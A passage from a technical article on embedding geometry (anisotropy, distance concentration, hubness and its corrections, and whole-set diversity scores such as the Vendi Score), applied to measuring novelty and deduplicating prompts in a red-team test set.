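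Parupudi classed an encoder as anisotropic if one dimension held more than 1% of the total variance.

| | Nine anisotropic encoders | Ten well-spread encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with cosine | 0.324 | 0.602 |
| Gain from the best alternative metric | 0.055 | 0.001 |
| Change in cosine's correlation after removal of the ten strongest directions | +0.093 | −0.014 |

The rank-based metric by itself gained 0.053 on the anisotropic encoders, so the result does not depend on choosing the best metric after seeing the scores. But even with the best alternative metric, these encoders score about 0.38, well below the well-spread encoders with plain cosine. Choosing a better encoder helps far more than changing the metric. Switching to Euclidean distance does not help, because it ranks vectors of length 1 exactly as cosine does.

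The type of training did not fully determine whether the alternative metrics helped. They helped E5-Mistral-7B, which is anisotropic despite its contrastive training, but not multilingual BERT, a plain language model whose embeddings are well spread. Neither model size nor the length of the vectors explained the gains. The share of variance in the largest dimension explained them much better, with a linear correlation of 0.95 across encoders, or 0.91 without the extreme case of GPT-2.

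The average cosine between random pairs was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.69. This fits the derivation, since a constant shared component raises the average without changing the ranking. E5-large has a higher average (0.696) than the language model Qwen2.5-7B (0.572), but its largest dimension accounts for only 0.2% of the variance, compared with 15% for Qwen. E5-large therefore mainly needs a different threshold, whereas with Qwen, cosine ranks more pairs in the wrong order and the best alternative metric improves on cosine by 0.067.

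Parupudi tested the effect of the dominant directions by removing them from the vectors and scoring every pair again. On the anisotropic encoders, removing one direction cut the advantage of the alternative metrics by 38%, and removing ten cut it by 87%. Removing ten random directions cut it by only 10%, so the 87% reduction depended on which directions were removed.

The experiment is still not proof, as Parupudi acknowledges, because removing a direction also removes anything else it encodes. Only one encoder in the study has well-spread embeddings and still does poorly with cosine, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of anisotropy from that of a generally weak encoder. The texts were also short, and most of the encoders were built for English.

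A well-spread encoder can still rate two texts as similar because they share words, even when their meanings differ. The PAWS dataset contains sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. Using cosine as the metric, the well-spread encoders reached a correlation of only 0.236 on these pairs, compared with 0.593 on ordinary questions from Quora. No alternative metric improved the PAWS result. Correcting for anisotropy is therefore unlikely to separate the household questions about the hidden present and the hidden diary.

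### Centring, removing directions and whitening

Centring subtracts the average vector from every embedding. This completely removes a shared part that is the same in every text, but if the shared part differs in size between texts, each text keeps the difference between its own amount and the average. Removing each vector's whole component along the average direction removes this difference too, but also loses any information it may carry, for example about text length.

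The builder also has to decide which texts to average. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025), a study of 29 encoders, uses 100,000 sentences from English Wikipedia. An average over the test set would also capture what the prompts really have in common. Mu and Viswanath make a similar point about an earlier method that computed its direction separately for each dataset. On a set of headlines, that direction may encode what news articles share. Centring on the test set also means that adding new prompts can change the distance between two old ones.

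Liu and Shu's warning about rescaling vectors after centring also applies here. They prefer measures that centring doesn't change and that need no rescaling, such as the squared distance from each text to its group's average, computed among texts of similar length. They also recommend reporting the random-pair baseline and the share of variance in the strongest directions before drawing conclusions about similarity.

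A stronger correction centres the vectors and then removes the directions along which they vary most. Mu and Viswanath delete roughly one direction for every hundred dimensions, which would be seven or eight for a 768-dimensional encoder. This improved agreement with human similarity ratings by 4% on average across 21 datasets of sentence pairs, with sentence vectors made by averaging word vectors.

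The strongest directions can also carry useful information, which is presumably why removing them slightly hurt Parupudi's well-spread encoders. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) found that tense dominated the vectors of verbs, and that removing the dominant directions made the vectors better suited to tasks about meaning. But tense may matter in a safety test set. "How did pupils forge notes from their teachers?" asks about the past, while "How do pupils forge notes from their teachers?" is closer to a request for instructions. A correction that discards tense could make the second question look like a duplicate of the first.

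Whitening goes further and gives every direction the same variance. *WhiteningBERT* (2021) applies it to sentence vectors with the formula

x̃ = (x − μ) U D^(−1/2)

Here μ is the average vector, the columns of U are the directions of greatest variance, and D holds the variance along each direction. The formula centres the vectors, rotates them so that their entries are uncorrelated, and divides each entry by its standard deviation. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) uses a version with fewer dimensions to choose training data for language models.

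Whitening gives every direction equal variance, which magnifies weak directions even if they contain mostly noise. It also shrinks the gaps between groups. Suppose prompts about two harms form equal groups whose centres are 6 units apart, with a standard deviation of 1 inside each group in every direction. Along the line between the centres, the overall standard deviation is √(1 + 3²), or about 3.2. Whitening divides by this figure, so the gap falls from 6 to 1.9, while the spread in the other directions stays at 1. The difference between the harms becomes harder to see against the differences within each group.

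Whitening a small test set can make every pair of prompts equally similar. The vectors of 300 prompts vary in at most 299 directions, however many dimensions the encoder has. If they vary in all 299 and the builder whitens every direction using the set's own variances, each pair ends up with a cosine of −1/299, so a paraphrase is as far from the original as an unrelated prompt is. The builder can avoid this by estimating the variances from a much larger collection or keeping only a few directions.

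### Is anisotropy inherent, and does it do harm?

Researchers disagree about whether anisotropy is inherent to Transformers. A common explanation is that it comes from training on text in which some words are far more frequent than others. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) also found it in models whose training should avoid that problem and in models trained on data other than text. Machina and Mercer (2024) disagree in *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers*, citing large Pythia models as counterexamples.

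For someone choosing an encoder, the cause of anisotropy matters less than how anisotropic the encoder is after training. Nine of Parupudi's ten contrastively trained encoders had well-spread embeddings by the variance criterion, but random pairs still had an average similarity above 0.3 in five of them.

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) distinguishes average cosine similarity from IsoScore, which measures how evenly the variance fills all dimensions. In Parupudi's data, E5-large looks more anisotropic than BERT by average cosine similarity (0.696 against 0.549) but less anisotropic by IsoScore (0.118 against 0.064, where higher means more even).

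Embeddings that are anisotropic across a whole collection may be more evenly spread within parts of it. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, argue that language models' vectors form separate clusters and are evenly spread within each one. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy* partly supports this. It grouped word vectors and centred each group, after which the vectors from BERT and RoBERTa looked almost evenly spread, but those from GPT-2 did not. A prompt's nearest neighbours often lie in its own cluster, so for some encoders the crowding of the whole collection may be a poor guide to the comparisons that decide a novelty score.

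In *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?*, Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023) changed how evenly text vectors were spread, then clustered them, and found only a limited effect on cluster quality. Clustering relies on relative distances, which a constant component shared by all the vectors doesn't change, so their result doesn't show that a duplicate cut-off chosen for one encoder will work for another.

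## Nearest neighbours and hubs in high dimensions

Nearest neighbours can be misleading even when an encoder spreads its vectors evenly. In spaces with hundreds of dimensions, the distances between random points become nearly equal, an effect known as distance concentration. A few points, called hubs, are also among the nearest neighbours of very many others. Both effects follow from simple models of random data, which text embeddings only partly resemble.

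### Why distances between random points become similar

Take two random points x and y with m independent coordinates. Their squared distance is a sum with one term per coordinate:

d² = Z₁ + … + Zₘ, where Zᵢ = (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

If each term has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the sum has mean mμ and standard deviation σ√m. The mean grows faster than the standard deviation because large differences in some coordinates offset small ones in others. Taking the square root gives a distance of about √(mμ), with a standard deviation of about σ/(2√μ), which no longer depends on m. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is therefore

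CV ≈ σ / (2μ√m)

as Lopez Fune (2026) derives in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*. For standard normal coordinates, μ is 2 and σ is √8, so the CV is about 0.71/√m.

A second measure, relative contrast, compares the farthest and nearest points from a given query:

relative contrast = (d_max − d_min) / d_min

The table gives both measures for standard normal data. The contrast figures are estimates for 500 points, based on the same approximation.

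| Dimensions | Coefficient of variation | Relative contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 384 | 0.036 | 0.21 |
| 768 | 0.026 | 0.14 |
| 3,072 | 0.013 | 0.07 |

With 3,072 dimensions, the farthest of the 500 points is only about 7% farther away than the nearest.

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) proved a more general result in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* If the variance of the distances, divided by the square of their mean, shrinks to zero as dimensions are added, then the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest converges in probability to 1. Independent coordinates meet this condition, and so do some correlated ones. In a simulation with a million uniformly distributed points, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20.

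Lopez Fune ran similar simulations with 500 points in 2 to 10,000 dimensions, drawn from seven distributions, including skewed, sparse and heavy-tailed ones. As the dimension rose, the coefficient of variation fell at the predicted rate, the relative contrast shrank, and small perturbations changed the top-ranked neighbour more often. After standardisation, the distributions gave nearly identical cosine similarities above about 100 dimensions. Lopez Fune concludes that the loss of contrast is an intrinsic property of high-dimensional representation spaces. The simulations can't establish that for text encoders, because every point was random noise. Lopez Fune acknowledges that structure in real embeddings may strengthen or weaken the effect.

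Even for random data, concentration harms a duplicate filter less than one would expect from these figures. The cosine of two centred random vectors has a standard deviation of about 1/√m, or 0.051 with 384 dimensions, so the cosine distances between unrelated texts would cluster tightly around 1. A paraphrase at a distance of 0.15, such as candidate B in the household example, would be almost 17 standard deviations below that average, so concentration makes it easier to spot.

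High dimensionality makes only the comparisons between unrelated texts less reliable. If one candidate's nearest neighbour is at 0.86 and another's is at 0.88, the gap may be due to chance. A builder who sorts candidates by novelty and keeps the top hundred, or who repeatedly adds the point farthest from those already selected, relies on these small gaps.

### Vector length and intrinsic dimension

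Text embeddings have far more structure than independent noise, because their coordinates depend on one another and texts about the same subject form groups. The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is, roughly, the number of independent ways in which its items vary, and it can be much lower than the number of entries in each vector. Beyer and colleagues showed why this matters by generating points from two random numbers each and spreading these over up to 100 coordinates. The contrast between near and far points stayed about as high as in one or two dimensions, however many coordinates they used.

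They also describe two cases in which neighbours remain meaningful in high dimensions. In the first, the query has an exact or very close match. In the second, the query falls inside a well-separated cluster, but only the cluster is informative, because its members are all about equally far from the query. For a test set, this would mean that the embeddings can show which group a new prompt belongs to without reliably showing which member it most resembles.

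Ting and Zhu (2021), in *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel*, observe that distances concentrate less in practice than the mathematics suggests. Classifiers that label an item by its nearest neighbours still work on high-dimensional data, but they would be guessing if concentration were complete. The paper gives the data's low intrinsic dimension as one possible explanation.

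Nearest neighbours in text embeddings can also carry information about topic. Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, classified news items by their nearest neighbours under all-MiniLM-L12-v2, an encoder with 384 dimensions. The error rate on AG News, which has four topics, was 8.8%, compared with about 75% for guessing. The experiment did not test distinctions as fine as a difference in harm.

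Estimates of intrinsic dimension can differ widely between collections of text. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) estimated about 55 for film reviews represented in 11,885 dimensions, but 3,226 for newsgroup posts represented in 7,827. Both used word-count vectors, so the estimates may not apply to neural encoders.

A builder can get a more relevant figure from the test set itself by estimating how many independent dimensions would produce the observed spread of distances. For centred random vectors with m independent dimensions, the coefficient of variation (CV) of the cosine distance, its standard deviation divided by its mean, is about 1/√m, so the estimate is 1/CV². If random pairs of prompts have an average cosine distance of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the CV is 0.125 and the estimate is 64, whether the encoder's vectors have 384 entries or 3,072.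 A constant shared component, the simplest form of anisotropy, multiplies every distance by the same factor and leaves the estimate unchanged. Clusters and duplicates widen the spread and lower the estimate, so it measures how concentrated the distances are rather than the number of real directions of meaning.

Hubs can form even when distances show little concentration. In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025), the internal vectors of five language models generally produced misleading hubs under ordinary distance measures, even though the distances did not always concentrate.

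### Counting hubs

The k-occurrence of a point, written Nₖ(x), is the number of other points that have x among their k nearest neighbours. Every point has k nearest neighbours, so the average k-occurrence is always k. Hubs have counts much higher than k, and antihubs have counts at or near zero.

Suppose the household assistant's test set contains five prompts:

- **A:** "How can I find out where my sister hid my birthday present?"
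- **G:** "How do I get my uncle to tell me who is coming to the surprise party?"
- **D:** "Write a note in my teacher's name that cancels Friday's homework."
- **L:** "Write a letter from my coach that excuses me from practice."
- **H:** "Can you help me with something without anyone noticing?"

Prompts A and G are both about spoiling a surprise, D and L are both about forging a message, and H is a vague request. The distances in this example are invented. H is 0.38 from A and 0.40 from each of the others. A and G are 0.42 apart, as are D and L, and every remaining pair is 0.80 apart. H is therefore the nearest neighbour of all four specific prompts, and A is the nearest neighbour of H. With k = 1, the number of times each prompt appears as a nearest neighbour is 4 for H, 1 for A, and 0 for G, D and L.

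Researchers usually summarise such counts by their skewness:

skewness = average of [(Nₖ(x) − k) / s]³

where s is the standard deviation of the counts. Cubing gives great weight to a few very high counts. A symmetric distribution has a skewness of 0, Nielsen and colleagues consider 3 already high, and the five household prompts have a skewness of about 1.3.

The Robin Hood score instead measures how much would have to move from high counts to low ones to make them all equal. For n points, Nielsen and Hansen give it as

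Robin Hood score = Σ |Nₖ(x) − k| / [2k(n − 1)]

The household prompts have a Robin Hood score of (3 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1)/8, or 0.75. A score of 0 would mean that every prompt appears equally often. A few extreme hubs affect this score much less than they affect skewness. If the score falls while skewness stays high, most of the neighbour lists have become more balanced but a few large hubs remain.

### Why central points become hubs

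Let c be the average of all the points. For a point x and a randomly drawn point y,

average squared distance from x to y = ‖x − c‖² + V

where V is the average squared distance of the points from c. A point close to the centre is therefore closer than average to all the others taken together. This is true in any number of dimensions, but it has little effect on nearest neighbours in two or three. A large dataset in three dimensions usually has some point right beside y, and that point beats any central point farther away. Geometry also sets a limit there: Radovanović and colleagues note that a point can be the single nearest neighbour of at most 11 others in three dimensions, and that this limit grows exponentially as dimensions are added.

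In high dimensions there is usually no point right beside y. With the centre at the origin, the squared distance is

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y

The term ‖y‖² is the same for every possible neighbour x of y, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The ranking depends on −2x·y, which changes with y, and on ‖x‖², which gives x the same advantage or disadvantage for every y. For standard normal data, ‖x‖² accounts for about a third of the variation in the ranking.

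That third is enough to produce very unequal counts. Suppose there are 10,000 standard normal points in a very high dimension, with k = 10. By a normal approximation, a point two standard deviations closer to the centre than usual appears in about 89 lists. A point at the typical distance from the centre appears in fewer than one on average, and nearly half of all points appear in none. These large differences in counts can go with small differences in distance. With 768 dimensions, the point nearer the centre is only 2.5% closer to a random point than a typical point is.

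Radovanović and colleagues found the same trend in simulations with 10,000 points and k = 5:

| Dimensions | Skewness, uniform data | Skewness, normal data |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 1.54 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 5.45 | 19.21 |

These figures are for Euclidean distance. With cosine distance, normally distributed data centred on the origin produced no hubs, because cosine ignores the length of a vector and no direction is more central than another. Anisotropic embeddings can have hubs even with cosine distance, because a text with an unusually large shared component points closer to the average direction and so has a higher cosine with texts in general. BGE placed longer Reddit comments closer to the average direction in Liu and Shu's test, so long prompts would be natural candidates for hubs under encoders like it.

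Real data usually form several groups, so hubs tend to lie near the centre of a group rather than of the whole collection. Radovanović and colleagues examined 50 real datasets and found that skewness correlated more strongly with estimated intrinsic dimension (0.80) than with the vectors' number of dimensions (0.62).

They also shuffled the values of each feature among the items, which keeps each feature's distribution but breaks the links between features. In a set of spoken letters with 617 features and an intrinsic dimension of about 14, this raised the skewness from 1.1 to 6.5. Shuffling didn't change the number of features, so the increase came from making them independent. Intrinsic dimension doesn't explain everything, though. Of the two text collections, the film reviews had a far lower estimated intrinsic dimension than the newsgroup posts, but their skewness was 8.8, compared with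 2.0 for the posts.

### Hubs in text embeddings

Nielsen and Hansen tested hubness directly in Sentence-BERT encoders. The encoders are several years old, but all-MiniLM-L12-v2 and all-mpnet-base-v2 belong to families used in several of the studies described above. They measured skewness with k = 10 and tried to predict each text's category from its nearest neighbours, then corrected the neighbour relations and repeated both measurements.

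| Encoder | Skewness on 20 Newsgroups, before and after | Error on 20 Newsgroups, before and after | Skewness on AG News, before |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 11.45 → 1.88 | 0.324 → 0.300 | 1.91 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 11.53 → 1.98 | 0.295 → 0.272 | 1.81 |
| multi-qa-distilbert-cos-v1 | 7.58 → 1.89 | 0.318 → 0.289 | 1.90 |
| all-distilroberta-v1 | 6.61 → 2.05 | 0.322 → 0.296 | 1.93 |

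The correction removed most of the skewness on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts, but only 7% to 9% of the errors, so most of the errors had other causes. Removing hubs may not explain even that whole reduction, because one step of the correction also weakens dominant dimensions. On AG News and a third dataset, Yahoo Answers, where skewness was already about 2, the correction did not meaningfully improve accuracy.

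Hubness depends on the texts as well as the encoder. The same four encoders were strongly affected on one dataset but only mildly on another, Yahoo Answers. All four had seen Yahoo Answers in training, and Nielsen and Hansen suspect that training on a dataset can reduce hubness there. Encoders they trained without Yahoo Answers had more hubs on that dataset. Red-team prompts are unlike most training text, so low skewness on a public benchmark is only weak evidence that an encoder will have few hubs on them. An encoder that spreads texts widely may still have many hubs. In Parupudi's comparison, random pairs had the lowest average similarity under all-mpnet-base, but all-mpnet-base-v2 has the highest skewness in the table.

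Some of the largest hubs on 20 Newsgroups contained no text. The collection has 268 entries that are empty or contain only whitespace. Before correction, 10 of them appeared in more than 100 neighbour lists each, while 252 appeared in none. The encoder probably gives all the empty entries the same vector, so they are equally close to any other text, and the software fills the ten places in a list with the same ten entries every time. If so, most of these antihubs were exact copies of the hubs. A builder who took a count of zero as a sign of novelty would have kept 252 blank entries.

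In *HypRAG*, Madhu, Bui and colleagues (2026) searched 100,000 passages from the MS MARCO collection with 6,980 queries and recorded the top ten results for each query. With the conventional encoder they used as a baseline for the new type they introduce, the number of times each passage appeared in these results had a skewness of 71.3, and 74.3% of the passages never appeared.

The second figure should be compared with a baseline, because 6,980 queries with ten results each fill only 69,800 places. Even if no passage appeared twice, 30.2% of the passages would go unretrieved, and about 50% would if the results were random, so the excess over chance is about 24 percentage points. Their own encoder left 61.6% unretrieved, about 12 points more than chance, with a skewness of 17.0. Some excess is legitimate, since some passages answer more queries than others. The skewness of 71.3 is harder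 to dismiss, because random results would give about 1.2.

These counts also differ from Nielsen and Hansen's because they come from separate queries, not from the passages' own neighbour lists. This setup is closer to that of a novelty filter, which compares new candidates with an archive. The corresponding check counts how often each archived prompt is a candidate's nearest neighbour and compares that count with the number of nearest-neighbour places available.

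### How hubs and antihubs affect novelty scores

A hub in the reference set can lower the scores of many prompts. In the household example, H is the nearest neighbour of all four specific prompts, at a distance of 0.38 or 0.40. Without H, each would score 0.42. That difference is small, but a reviewer who looks up the closest existing prompt finds the same vague request all four times, rather than a prompt that breaks the same rule as the one being scored.

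Anisotropy can make the effect on distance much larger. If an unrelated reference prompt again has a shared part of 0.9, in a set where the usual value is 0.6, it is only about 0.27 from each ordinary prompt, while unrelated ordinary prompts are 0.40 from each other. A filter with a cut-off of 0.3 would therefore delete all the ordinary prompts as duplicates of the reference prompt.

A fixed cut-off does avoid one problem with neighbour lists, which always have k entries even if every entry is far away. With a cut-off, a prompt can have no match. Radovanović and colleagues note that hubness does not occur in graphs that link points closer than a fixed limit. A central prompt may still be within the limit of more prompts than usual, as in the anisotropic example, but every link is mutual.

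Not every hub is an error. Nielsen and colleagues also studied next-token prediction in language models, treating a token as close to a context if the model gives it a high probability there. The hubs were common tokens such as "the" and punctuation marks. On one set of texts, the Pythia model's top prediction was right 39% of the time when it was a hub and 28% of the time otherwise. Similarly, a prompt may appear in many nearest-neighbour lists because it is a general version of many requests, but someone has to read the largest hubs to tell whether that is the reason.

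Antihubs are harder to interpret. An antihub may be the only example of a rare harm, which is what a builder hopes to find, but it may also be a prompt with stray mark-up, a fragment of broken text or one of several identical copies. In a strongly hubbed set it may be an ordinary prompt, since nearly half of the points in the simple model above appear in no nearest-neighbour list.

A prompt's distance to its own nearest neighbour and its k-occurrence therefore answer different questions, and every combination of the two can occur:

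| | Appears in many lists | Appears in few or no lists |
|---|---|---|
| **Near its closest neighbour** | A typical prompt in a dense group | A near-copy, or a prompt at the edge of a group |
| **Far from its closest neighbour** | A central point that is slightly less far from everything than the rest | A rare harm, a formatting oddity or noise |

The nearest-neighbour score defines novelty by distance, not by count. Radovanović and colleagues found that points with low counts tend to be far from their own neighbours, but a low count can be a poor substitute for a large distance. Most of the blank newsgroup entries had a count of zero, even though each was at distance zero from its nearest neighbour.

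A simple check is to remove the largest hubs from the reference set and recompute the scores. If many candidates change rank, a few archived prompts were determining much of the original ranking.

### Correcting for hubs

Hubs make neighbour relations one-sided. A hub may be an item's nearest neighbour even though that item is not the hub's nearest neighbour. Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues (2012) compare two remedies in *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space*. Both count two items as close only if the distance between them is small compared with each item's distances to other items.

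Local scaling divides a distance by what is normal around each of the two items. In the version that Schnitzer and colleagues use in their tests,

scaled distance = d(x, y) / √(μₓ μᵧ)

where μₓ is the average distance from x to its k nearest neighbours. A hub is close to many items, so its average is small and its scaled distances grow relative to the others.

Mutual proximity asks how many other items are farther away than the pair are from each other. In its simplest form, it is the share of the n items that satisfy two conditions:

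mutual proximity = (number of items j with d(x, j) > d(x, y) and d(y, j) > d(x, y)) / n

A high value means that x and y are close by the standards of both. Applied to the five household prompts, with k = 3 for local scaling, the two methods give these results:

| Pair | Original distance | Scaled distance (lower is closer) | Mutual proximity (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H and A | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.6 |
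| H and G, D or L | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0 |
| A and G | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.4 |
| D and L | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.4 |
| Any other pair | 0.80 | about 1.5 | 0 |

The original nearest neighbour of D, the note in the teacher's name, is H, at a distance of 0.40. Three prompts are farther than 0.40 from D, but none is farther than that from H, so the mutual proximity of D and H is 0. A and G are both farther from D and from L than D and L are from each other, so the mutual proximity of D and L is 2/5. Both methods make L, the coach's letter, the nearest neighbour of D. Under local scaling, H is no longer any prompt's nearest neighbour. Under mutual proximity, H remains the nearest neighbour of A alone, because A is also the closest prompt to H. Both methods reduce the Robin Hood score from 0.75 to 0.25.

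The example works because the two prompts in each pair were already nearly as close to each other as to the hub. Neither method can recover a difference that the distances don't reflect. If two requests with different harms lie close together because they share most of their words, they will usually stay close after correction.

Nielsen and Hansen recommend adding a step before mutual proximity. It replaces the values in each dimension with draws from a standard normal distribution, keeping their rank order, and then scales every vector to length 1. On 20 Newsgroups, mutual proximity alone raised the skewness because it left the ten largest blank hubs in place. With both steps, every blank entry appeared in 4 to 17 lists. Deleting the blank entries first would have been simpler, and a builder should do that before measuring hubness.

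Correction is worth trying mainly when hubness is high. In Nielsen and Hansen's own models, the combined method reduced errors in every case with a skewness above 3. Results were mixed below that level, where Nielsen and Hansen suspect the transformation can damage useful structure more than it helps.

*When Style Similarity Scores Fail* (2026) reports a related pattern in image encoders. After a correction to cosine scores for artistic style, the encoder with the least skewed counts improved least on the hardest comparisons between neighbours, though the study presents this as an association, not proof. The results also show that an average over random pairs can hide the problem. For one encoder and collection, the correction raised the AUC (the probability of ranking a matching pair above a non-matching one) by only 0.002 on random pairs but by 0.019 on the hardest neighbours, which are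 the kind of comparison a novelty filter depends on.

*scikit-hubness* (Feldbauer, Rattei and Flexer, 2019) is a free Python package that calculates both hubness measures and applies both corrections. The exact methods need time and memory that grow with the square of the number of items, but the package includes faster approximations. Researchers are still developing alternatives. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) describes one that reduces skewness in searches that match text with images or video.

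However, the corrected values make poor novelty scores. Mutual proximity depends on ranks, so a prompt can keep the same value when everything else moves farther away. Local scaling compresses large distances. If an isolated prompt lies at distance d from each of its k nearest neighbours, its average distance to them is also d, and its scaled distance to a neighbour y is √(d/μᵧ). Doubling its distance from the rest of the set then raises the score by only about 41%, so the method understates the novelty of the most isolated prompts. It is safer to use the corrected values to choose which existing prompt to compare a candidate with, and then report the original distance between the two.

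## Scores that sum up the diversity of a whole set

A builder who wants to compare two versions of a test set needs one number for each version rather than a novelty score for every prompt. Su and colleagues found 21 whole-set scores that researchers compute from embeddings. A reported score is hard to interpret without its formula, because the names are inconsistent. "Remote-Clique" is the sum of all pairwise distances in one paper and their average in another, while "Diversity" and "Radius" are two names for the same quantity.

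### Five scores and what they reward

Let a set have n prompts, and let dᵢⱼ be the cosine distance between prompts i and j. The most common score averages this distance over all pairs:

mean pairwise distance = [2 / (n(n − 1))] Σ dᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs i < j

It rewards overall spread. Chamfer distance uses only the distance from each prompt to its nearest neighbour:

Chamfer distance = (1/n) Σᵢ min over j ≠ i of dᵢⱼ

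This score is the average of the prompts' novelty scores, each measured against the rest of the set. It is higher when prompts have fewer close matches, but it doesn't measure how far apart the groups of prompts are.

The Vendi Score starts from similarities. The builder puts the cosine similarities of all pairs into an n × n matrix, divides it by n, and computes its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ. These are non-negative numbers that sum to 1. Each is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along one of n perpendicular directions. The score is

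Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The Vendi Score runs from 1, when all prompts have the same vector, to n, the number of prompts, when all the vectors are perpendicular, so people read it as an effective number of distinct prompts. The score is higher when the vectors spread evenly over many directions. An encoder can't have more perpendicular directions than dimensions, so even 10,000 prompts score at most 384 with a 384-dimensional encoder.

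A minimum spanning tree connects all the prompts with n − 1 links of the smallest possible total length:

tree length = Σ dᵢⱼ over the links of the tree

It rewards prompts that lie away from all the others. An exact copy adds a link of length zero.

Graph entropy first divides each prompt's distances by their total, which gives shares that sum to 1:

graph entropy = −Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢⱼ ln fᵢⱼ, where fᵢⱼ = dᵢⱼ / Σₖ dᵢₖ

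This score rises as the distances between prompts become more even, and is highest when every prompt is equally far from all the others. Because it uses shares, doubling every distance doesn't change it.

The table applies the five scores to four invented sets of 100 prompts. In the first three sets, any two different prompts have perpendicular embeddings, so the distance between them is 1.

| Score | 100 different prompts | 10 different prompts, each appearing 10 times | 10 different prompts, one appearing 91 times | 100 rewordings, each 0.05 from all the others |
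|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Chamfer distance | 1.00 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Vendi Score | 100 | 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Tree length | 99 | 9 | 9 | 5.0 |
| Graph entropy | 459.5 | 450.0 | 241.3 | 459.5 |

Replacing 100 different prompts with 10 copies each of 10 prompts cuts the Vendi Score from 100 to 10, but mean distance falls only to 0.91 and graph entropy by only 2%. Graph entropy changes sharply when one prompt dominates the set, yet it gives 100 rewordings of a single request the highest possible score.

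Chamfer distance and tree length have other weaknesses. Chamfer distance is zero when every prompt has a copy, so it scores the evenly copied set lower than the one in which a single prompt fills 91 places. Tree length is 9 for both sets because it doesn't depend on how often each prompt appears.

### Why mean distance overlooks copies

Suppose every vector has length 1, and let m be their average. The squared length of m equals the average cosine over all n² ordered pairs, including the pairing of each vector with itself. Those n self-pairs each have a cosine of 1. If c̄ is the average cosine between different prompts, then

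‖m‖² = [n + n(n − 1)c̄] / n²

Solving for c̄ and subtracting it from 1 gives

c̄ = (n‖m‖² − 1) / (n − 1)

mean pairwise distance = n(1 − ‖m‖²) / (n − 1)

The score therefore depends only on the size of the set and ‖m‖, the length of its average vector. For the 100 different prompts, ‖m‖² is 0.01, and for the evenly copied set it is 0.1. The factor 1 − ‖m‖² falls only from 0.99 to 0.90, even though the copied set has a tenth as many distinct prompts.

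A more extreme case has 50 copies of one vector and 50 copies of its opposite. The average vector is zero, so the mean distance is 1.01, slightly higher than for 100 perpendicular prompts. Text encoders seldom place prompts in exactly opposite directions, but the example shows that the formula does not account for how many distinct positions the prompts occupy.

The score also rises little when a set that already covers many topics adds more. In a large set with k perpendicular topics of equal size, mean distance is about 1 − 1/k. Going from 10 topics to 20 raises the score from 0.90 to 0.95, but going from 40 to 50 raises it only from 0.975 to 0.98. A modest change in text length could hide such a difference, since length alone moved the average by much more in Liu and Shu's Reddit test.

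The identity makes mean distance very fast to compute. A set of 2.8 million prompts has almost 4 trillion pairs, but a program can find the average vector in one pass through the set.

### The "effective number" depends on the encoder

Take the shared component of 0.6 from the earlier example of anisotropy, which raises the similarity of perpendicular prompts from 0 to 0.6 and leaves that of exact copies at 1. For the 100 different prompts, the matrix now has one eigenvalue of 0.604 and 99 eigenvalues of 0.004. The Vendi Score becomes

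exp(0.604 ln(1/0.604) + 0.396 ln 250) ≈ 12

For the evenly copied set, the eigenvalues are 0.64 once and 0.04 nine times, and the score is about 4.2.

| Set | Vendi Score without the shared component | Vendi Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 different prompts | 100 | 12 |
| 10 different prompts, each appearing 10 times | 10 | 4.2 |

The shared component lowers the first set's "effective number" from 100 to 12, even though the prompts are the same. The first set used to score ten times as high as the second and now scores less than three times as high. The drop is proportionally greater for larger sets. With the shared component, 1,000 perpendicular prompts score about 31 rather than 1,000.

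The other four scores keep their proportions, since mean distance, Chamfer distance and tree length are all multiplied by 0.4 and graph entropy doesn't change. The normalised similarity that Kim and colleagues used for safety prompts would restore the Vendi Scores of 100 and 10 here. But with real texts, where the shared part varies, the corrected matrix can have negative eigenvalues, which leaves the Vendi Score undefined.

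The Vendi Score also has a parameter q, which sets how much weight rare items get. The usual version has q = 1. With q set to infinity, the score is one divided by the largest eigenvalue, so the 100 different prompts with the shared component would score 1.7 instead of 12. Vendi Scores are comparable only if they use the same encoder, similarity function and q.

### EmbDivBench

Su and colleagues tested all 21 scores in a benchmark called EmbDivBench. For each component of diversity (variety, balance and disparity), they built sequences of five datasets in which only that component changes. They used rank correlation, averaged over five random repetitions, to measure how closely each score's ordering of the five datasets matched the correct one. Every dataset has 10,000 items, because some scores, including tree length and graph entropy, grow with the size of the set.

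| Component | What changes across the five datasets | Recommended scores |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | The number of topics rises from 10 to 50 | Chamfer distance, tree length |
| Balance | Topic sizes go from equal to very unequal, with half of all items in one topic | Graph entropy |
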